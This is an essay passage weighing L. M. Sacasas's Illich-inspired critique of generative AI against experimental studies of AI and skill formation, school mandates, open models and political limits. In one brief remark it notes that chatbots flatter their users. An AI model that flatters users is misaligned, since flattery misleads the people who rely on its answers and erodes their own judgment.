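The gap came from the people who used the chatbot to get answers, 61 percent of the AI group in the second trial. They had done about as well as everyone else on a pretest, but afterward they solved only 65 percent of the problems and skipped 13 percent. Those who asked for hints solved 76 percent, almost the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the answer-seekers may have cared less about the task, especially as nobody was paid for correct answers. The sessions also lasted about fifteen minutes, while Sacasas worries about habits that last for years. Liu and colleagues describe a "misalignment" between immediate help and a person's long-term growth. That is close to Sacasas's use of the word, because the chatbot did exactly what people asked.

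In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people learning something new for their work. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write all of the code. On a 27-point quiz that both groups then took without AI, the AI group scored 4.15 points lower, which is about 15 percent of the total, though Shen and Tamkin give it as 17. The largest gap was in finding errors, probably because the programmers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster on average, although everyone in it finished and four of the 26 programmers without AI did not.

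Here, too, the way people used the assistant mattered. The four programmers who let it write everything were the quickest, at 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39 percent on the quiz. The seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and averaged 65 percent. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant, but learning the library seems to have added very little time. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with AI agents that write code with less input from the user.

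Schools provide more evidence, and some of it favors AI. In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford reviewed 52 studies that could test cause and effect. They found that students tended to learn more when they used AI to understand material than to produce work, but that neither use helped consistently. In a study by Bastani and colleagues, Turkish high school students who practiced mathematics with a general chatbot did worse on a later exam than those whose AI tutor gave hints instead of answers. But in a study by Contractor and Reyes, 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical topic with AI or with traditional resources, and the AI group knew more immediately afterward and a week later. The students who had used AI mainly to draft their essays wrote better ones at the time, but lost that advantage when they had to write without it.

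One result in the review complicates Sacasas's preference for a map and compass over GPS, which suggests that an AI tutor should make students work for the answer. Cao and colleagues tested this with 199 American college students. Some got the correct answer and an explanation at once, and others first got encouragement and hints. The second group reported more mental effort and independence, but the first group scored higher on the test. Effort evidently helps only when it goes into what a person is trying to learn.

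Another study supports Sacasas's argument better. Gardella and colleagues had 22 programmers work with either GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, or another person, then retested them alone about a week later. The Copilot group's performance fell more, and they had enjoyed the work less. The study is far too small to settle anything, but few others compare AI with help from another person, and Sacasas would like people to ask a neighbor instead of an AI.

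None of this shows deskilling over generations. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that companies' usage records show which tasks people do with AI but not whether they could do them alone, while experiments measure that ability only in narrow settings. Nobody can yet say whether AI is eroding skills across a population. The trials do support a more modest version of Sacasas's claim, which is that people who have AI do a task for them usually learn less from it than people who do it themselves.

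### Doing what one could not do before

A defender of AI can accept all these results and still say that Sacasas looks only at what people lose. Many people use AI to do things they could never do before and were never going to learn. A shopkeeper who cannot program can describe the inventory software she needs and have it the same day. In the studies of call centers, consulting, legal questions and writing that Shen and Tamkin cite, less experienced workers usually gained the most. Illich might seem to support this defense, since a chatbot, like GPS, meets several of his criteria for a convivial tool.

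These gains don't necessarily last. Shen and Tamkin also cite a study in which AI worked like an "exoskeleton" for consultants without technical training, who could do data science with it but not after they lost access to it. Beginners may not gain even while they have AI. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the evidence, describes a study of 36,000 users of the coding site GitHub, which found that less experienced programmers worked faster and wrote better code while Italy was blocking ChatGPT. However, the ban was in 2023, and models have improved so much since then that the result may no longer hold.

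Sacasas defends skills such as map reading because they are satisfying to have and let people help each other. The same defense applies to skills that generative AI replaces, when people could have learned them and would have been glad to. A shopkeeper whose only skill in making software is describing it to a chatbot has little to teach a neighbor who has the same chatbot.

Sacasas has much less to say to people who, without AI, would realistically have had no help. A tenant facing eviction who cannot afford a lawyer may use AI to understand her lease and write to her landlord. The idea that a letter worth writing is worth writing badly would not comfort her. Her case is also a problem for his use of Illich, who wanted laypeople to do more for themselves and professionals to control less. *Render Unto the Machine* presents AI as the next step in the history of the disabling professions, but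 here AI reduces lawyers' control, even if she now depends on an AI company instead of on lawyers she could not pay.

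## From tool to environment: whether people can still stand apart from AI

Many people encounter AI without deciding to use it. In *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage*, written in the second half of 2025, Sacasas objected to search results and software updates that bring in AI functions "nobody asked for", and to universities that require students to use AI. Ohio State had mandated AI as part of a program in "AI Fluency", and Purdue was making "AI competency" a condition of graduating. Sacasas also described how Gmail had started offering to summarize his conversations and finish his sentences, and he had to search through the settings to make it stop.

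The phrase "manufactured inevitability" adapts the title of *Manufacturing Consent*, Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky's book about the news media. Sacasas means that companies and institutions make AI's adoption look unavoidable by putting AI everywhere. He finds it curious that people who are sure AI will win also use so much money and power to impose it. This is less curious than he suggests, because a company can be certain that people will use AI and still spend heavily to get them to use its own. But rivalry between companies doesn't explain why a university would have an AI requirement for graduation. Sacasas points to the funding universities stand to receive from companies such as OpenAI and Google, but a university might also sincerely believe its graduates will need AI at work.

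Sacasas insists that people still have choices. He quotes Joseph Weizenbaum's remark that the myth of inevitability is "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience", since it lets decision-makers deny that they made a choice. But he also told Sam that nobody can put the genie back in the bottle. He borrows the idea of "technological momentum" from the historian Thomas Hughes. A new system can develop in several directions at first, but it becomes hard to work without as people build infrastructure around it. A university could drop an AI requirement fairly easily in its first year, but much less easily after rewriting its courses and signing contracts.

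Institutions also adopt AI to keep themselves going. Sacasas made an early version of this argument in *Apocalyptic AI* (2023), where he described AI as an effort to "shore up the old decrepit structures" of a modern order that was becoming hostile to people. He later told Sam, with Weizenbaum in mind, that the collapse of old systems would free people to imagine better forms of life. His own account of social deskilling makes this doubtful. If people can no longer nurse or teach one another, the sick have nobody to look after them when a hospital collapses. His argument works better for single procedures. An office could, for example, stop producing a report that nobody reads instead of having AI write it.

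### Whether AI is a radical monopoly

All this resembles what Illich called a radical monopoly, in which one kind of product dominates a need so completely that people cannot meet it any other way. Sacasas does not use the term for AI in the essay or the interview, but Illich's definition is clear enough to apply here.

The Gmail features are far from a radical monopoly, since Sacasas could turn them off and write his own sentences. The Purdue requirement is closer to one because a student there cannot graduate without AI, although she can go to another university. A true radical monopoly would change the conditions for people who abstain, as cars did in Los Angeles. Suppose that AI lets each job applicant send hundreds of letters, and employers use AI to sort them. Someone who writes five careful letters without AI then has no human reader, and may need AI to get noticed. Nobody has forbidden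 her to write her own letters, just as nobody forbade walking in Los Angeles. Competition between chatbot makers would not help her.

AI has no such hold over most needs, since people can still write, learn and ask each other for advice without it. The comparison is more useful as a warning about particular activities, such as applying for jobs, than as a description of AI in general. Hughes's idea of momentum also helps explain why Illich thought people usually discover a radical monopoly too late.

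### The attack on "just a tool"

On 22 June 2026 Sacasas went further in *Your AI Is Not a Tool*, writing that AI "is an environment, and you are in it". He was arguing against the common claim that technology is just a tool and what matters is how people use it. People who say this seem to be thinking of something like a hammer, which does nothing until someone picks it up and doesn't change the person who uses it. Sacasas thinks nearly twenty years of smartphones and social media have refuted this view, because they changed even their most vigilant users.

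He relies here on the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who argued that a medium affects people regardless of its content. McLuhan compared the content to meat that a burglar brings to distract the watchdog. A chatbot's answers would be the meat. A user who carefully checks every answer for mistakes may not notice that she has stopped forming her own view before asking.

The essay contradicts *Tools for Conviviality* less than its title suggests. AI is still a tool in the broad sense Illich used in 1973, which included schools and highways. Sacasas rejects the everyday sense, in which a tool is a separate instrument under its user's control. Illich doubted that view too. He described a Mexican villager who was killed by a car while playing dominoes, and the road was not something the man could choose to use or stop using. In a footnote, Sacasas acknowledges that Illich later found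 his own early work inadequate, but he still recommends the 1973 book.

One reader of the essay defended the word "tool" on practical grounds. Companies invite people to see AI as a friend, a tutor or a conscious mind, and calling it a tool counters those expectations. This is a good reason to call AI a tool, but it doesn't show that AI is *just* a tool.

"Environment" also covers two claims that need different evidence. The first is that AI surrounds people who never chose it, because their employers, universities and search engines use it. Sacasas had already given good examples of this. The second is his claim that AI works on its users "from the inside out", however careful they are, which examples of unwanted software cannot establish.

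### Whether care protects the user

Sacasas cites two people who work with AI. A reader at a company of 600,000 people told him that the teams using AI most carefully were losing "the ability to tell a good option from a merely safe one". A computer scientist said he could feel subtle shifts in his own awareness and judgment and could see the harm to junior colleagues. Sacasas admits that this evidence is anecdotal. The teams that use AI most carefully may have been the most cautious to begin with, and so would have preferred safe options anyway.

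Sacasas relies for research on Charley Johnson's essay *AI Can Change Your Mind Without You Noticing*, from the newsletter Untangled, which discusses two recent studies. Johnson reports that just under one in five people caught an error and thought their way past it. He thinks most people can believe they are extending their own thinking while they surrender to the way AI has framed a question. Sacasas also quotes Johnson's bolder conclusion that someone can reject every suggestion and still end up somewhere she would not have gone alone.

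The figure of one in five does not support that bolder conclusion. It suggests that successful vigilance is rare, but the people who caught the error seem to have benefited from it. Sacasas needs evidence about people who were careful and changed anyway. The right study would compare people who saw AI's suggestions and rejected them with people who never saw any. If the two groups' opinions differed afterward, care would have failed to protect the first group, at least on that occasion. It would take much longer to find out whether their judgment had become worse, because a change of opinion can also come from reading a newspaper and is not itself a sign of worse judgment.

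Sacasas has another argument that needs no experiment. He cites Pascal's criticism of the Stoics for assuming that people can always do what they can do once. Anyone can check one answer from a chatbot, but few people will check the four-hundredth as closely, particularly if, as Sacasas believes, designers build these machines to wear down vigilance. This argument is more convincing than the claim that care is "beside the point" because it explains why careful people slip and gives them a reason to use AI less often.

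### Using AI to extend thought

Charley Johnson was replying to Steven Johnson, an author who helped Google develop its research assistant NotebookLM. In *Cognitive Uploading*, an essay in his newsletter Adjacent Possible, Steven Johnson describes using AI to take in more information and understand it better, rather than handing thought over to it. For example, a reader can have AI make a quiz from any text. When she gets a question wrong, she can press a button to see the chatbot's explanation of why another answer was better, with links to the passages she misunderstood. Until recently, he points out, only people who could afford a personal tutor had this kind of help.

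Steven Johnson knows that chatbots flatter their users, so he advises asking them for counterarguments. Charley Johnson answers that an objection written by AI is also a fluent argument that the user didn't come up with, and that the user can surrender to it as easily as to the original claim. But the same is true of an objection in a textbook, and students learn from textbooks. Links to the source also help, because a reader who follows them can discover that the chatbot's explanation was wrong.

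The experiments on learning mostly support Steven Johnson here, since people tended to learn more when they used AI to understand material than when they used it to produce work. His case is weaker when the same chatbot will also write the essay, because a student who intends to use it for quizzes all term may ask it for the essay in a bad week.

### The Pope's encyclical

Sacasas finds the language of tools even in a document he admires, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, *Magnifica humanitas*. e-flux journal's *Editorial* (2026) summarizes the encyclical as a call for AI to serve human dignity, solidarity and the common good. Leo writes that technology is not neutral, because it takes on the characteristics of the people who "devise, finance, regulate and use it". Sacasas quotes his friend Antón Barba-Kay, who objects that people who call technology neutral mean exactly this, that it can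 do good or ill depending on us. Barba-Kay compares the advice to use AI vigilantly to advice to snort cocaine "with a pinch of salt".

Barba-Kay is a little unfair to Leo. If the people who design and finance a chatbot shape it before anyone uses it, a user's good intentions alone cannot undo their influence. Leo's sentence therefore gives a reason to regulate companies as well as to advise users. But Illich denied in 1973 that tools are neutral, and his view was closer to Barba-Kay's.

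The comparison with drugs also has a weakness. Barba-Kay says that digital technologies are "as multifarious as language" and change the conditions under which people choose and think. Language changes those conditions too, and people don't treat that as a reason to avoid it. Someone who accepts his description still has to look at what a particular use of AI does to people.

### From tools to systems

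Sacasas's idea of an environment also comes from Illich's later work. Illich came to think he had missed a change, around the middle of the twentieth century, from an age of tools to an age of systems. According to *Ivan Illich on deschooling, conviviality, and systems*, an overview on the education website infed, he explored this change in his book *In the Vineyard of the Text*. Sacasas knows of no place where Illich developed the distinction at length, so he reconstructs it himself. He suggests that people cannot stand outside a system in the way they can stand over a tool.

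Over the same period, Illich's attention shifted from what tools let people do to how they make people see. In 1988 he said he wanted to gather a group to think about "what tools do to our perception". In his talk honoring Ellul, he argued that instruments designed to extend the senses end up making them useless, and that people consume images and sounds to dull the pain of having lost reality. Someone who checks a weather app without looking out of the window is a mild example of the first claim. In *Philosophy… Artifacts… Friendship*, Illich (1996) called our perceptions largely "technogenic", or produced by technology. He wrote that a person learning to pray now lives at a distance from the water, sunlight, soil and weather that were once signs of God's presence.

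Sacasas was drawing on this side of Illich long before the essay on AI. He wrote about the Ellul talk in *Technique, Perception, and Friendship*, a post on his old blog. On the last day of 2020, according to the podcast directory Chartable, he introduced an episode with Illich's words about a society "that has become a system". He published "Surviving the Show" in 2021. Illich had sought ways to keep the senses alive in lands devastated by what he called the "show". Chartable's summary of a May 2021 episode fits the essay. It describes people's experience of their senses as having a history and proposes "an askesis of perception". *Askesis* is Greek for training or exercise, and the root of "asceticism".

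So Sacasas had both the diagnosis and the remedy before ChatGPT existed. In *Your AI Is Not a Tool*, he says that all electronic and digital media are environments too. This makes his position consistent but leaves him little to say about what AI adds. He compares AI to a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with requests until it stops working, except that the target is the human mind. But he concedes that one could say much the same of the smartphone and that AI merely makes such attacks easier.

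### The asceticism of perception

Sacasas proposes this training as an alternative to media literacy, which teaches people facts and concepts about media. He thinks knowing how a chatbot works does not change what a person notices while using one. McLuhan similarly wrote in a 1972 letter that it is easy to spread ideas but difficult to train new perception. Illich wanted people to reclaim their senses partly for the sake of friendship. Someone who keeps glancing at a phone during dinner hears what a friend says but may miss that the friend is upset.

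Illich told readers in 1996 that he was arguing for detachment and asked them not to take him for a technophobe. Sacasas calls this asceticism an unfinished project, and his essay does not say what anyone should do each day. Meals without phones, walks without headphones and first drafts without AI would seem to fit.

A longtime reader of the newsletter raised a serious objection in the comments. If smartphones deform "even the most vigilant and virtuous user", as the essay claims, it is unclear what training can do. Asceticism also looks very much like learning to use AI wisely if it means learning what to refuse and when, yet the essay's last sentence tells readers to stop thinking about using AI wisely.

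This objection defeats the essay's most sweeping claims. The computer scientist at lunch could feel his judgment shifting, so AI had not taken away his ability to notice. A more modest claim survives, that AI affects careful users too and that checking each answer does not protect them enough. Training can still help if that is true, because it doesn't rely on willpower every time someone opens the chatbot, as careful use does. Religious ascetics kept fixed fasts and rules, often alongside others, so they did not have to decide at every meal. Someone who never uses AI on Sundays has less to resist and also finds out every week what she can still do without it. Such a rule would also answer Pascal's point about the Stoics, but Sacasas should acknowledge that it is a way of using AI wisely.

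### The case for convivial AI

Some people think certain kinds of AI could pass Illich's tests. Another of Sacasas's readers complained that "AI" lumps chatbots together with small systems that run on one computer and do one job. A historian could, for example, transcribe interviews on her laptop with an open model, which anybody can download. She can use it or ignore it, and no company can add features to her copy or take it away. It compares well with Illich's example of the telephone.

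In Boston Review (2024), Evgeny Morozov describes having ChatGPT code an app for him in less than an afternoon. In fifteen minutes, the app gave him sixty personalized stories, with hours of audio in six languages. Illich wanted everyone to have tools that fit their own purposes. Morozov had such a tool, but he needed a large company's chatbot to make it.

In a passage quoted by Front Porch Republic, Tyler Austin Harper uses Illich to distinguish uses of AI that "legitimately empower human beings" from those that take core human activities out of human hands, such as a hypothetical AI concierge that handles dating. Harper admits that this distinction requires an idea of human nature, which makes many people on the left uneasy. The Front Porch Republic writer adds that Illich's own idea of human nature was theological. Josh Brake is less hopeful than Harper. In *The Anti-conviviality of Generative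 AI*, he imagines that Illich would have judged generative AI as a whole to be anti-convivial.

Small and open models address the complaint about features nobody asked for, because their users decide what to install, but not the complaint about lost skills. A student who uses a model on her own laptop to write her essay learns no more than one who uses a company's chatbot. The historian is in a different position if she never cared about transcribing as a skill and spends the time she saves reading the interviews. Someone who judges AI as a single environment will miss this difference, which becomes clear when we ask Illich's older question about what a tool does to people's abilities.

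### Personal discipline and political limits

Discipline does little for the student at Purdue, who has to show AI competency however well she has trained her attention. Illich's earlier answer was political. On 5 September 2026, Sacasas posted, without comment, a passage from *Tools for Conviviality* that lists ways the growth of mass production can destroy a society. It can make the surroundings hostile, extinguish the free use of people's natural abilities, isolate people, or divide a community into extremes and narrow specialties. It can also speed up social change until law and custom no longer offer guidance. Illich concludes that enterprises that threaten society in these ways "cannot be tolerated", whoever owns them.

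The post does not mention AI or propose a law. Of the dangers on Illich's list, speed may be the easiest for a legislature to act on, because people can see that AI is changing faster than the rules without having to measure perception. A law could require companies to leave AI features off until a user turns them on, or make universities wait some years before requiring AI. Either law would be far milder than the speed limit Illich proposed for traffic. Both would protect people who don't want AI, but not those who want it and come to depend on it.

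Political limits also need citizens who can recognize that something has gone wrong, and Illich feared in his later years that systems were damaging that ability. Weizenbaum, whom Sacasas quotes at length, called for courage in small settings, where people worry about their careers and about those with power over them. Sacasas told Sam that he can do a few things in his own household but more with others in a small community. The parents of the sixth grader whose school laptop kept offering to write her essays could start by asking other parents whether they had noticed it too, then go to the school together to have the feature switched off.
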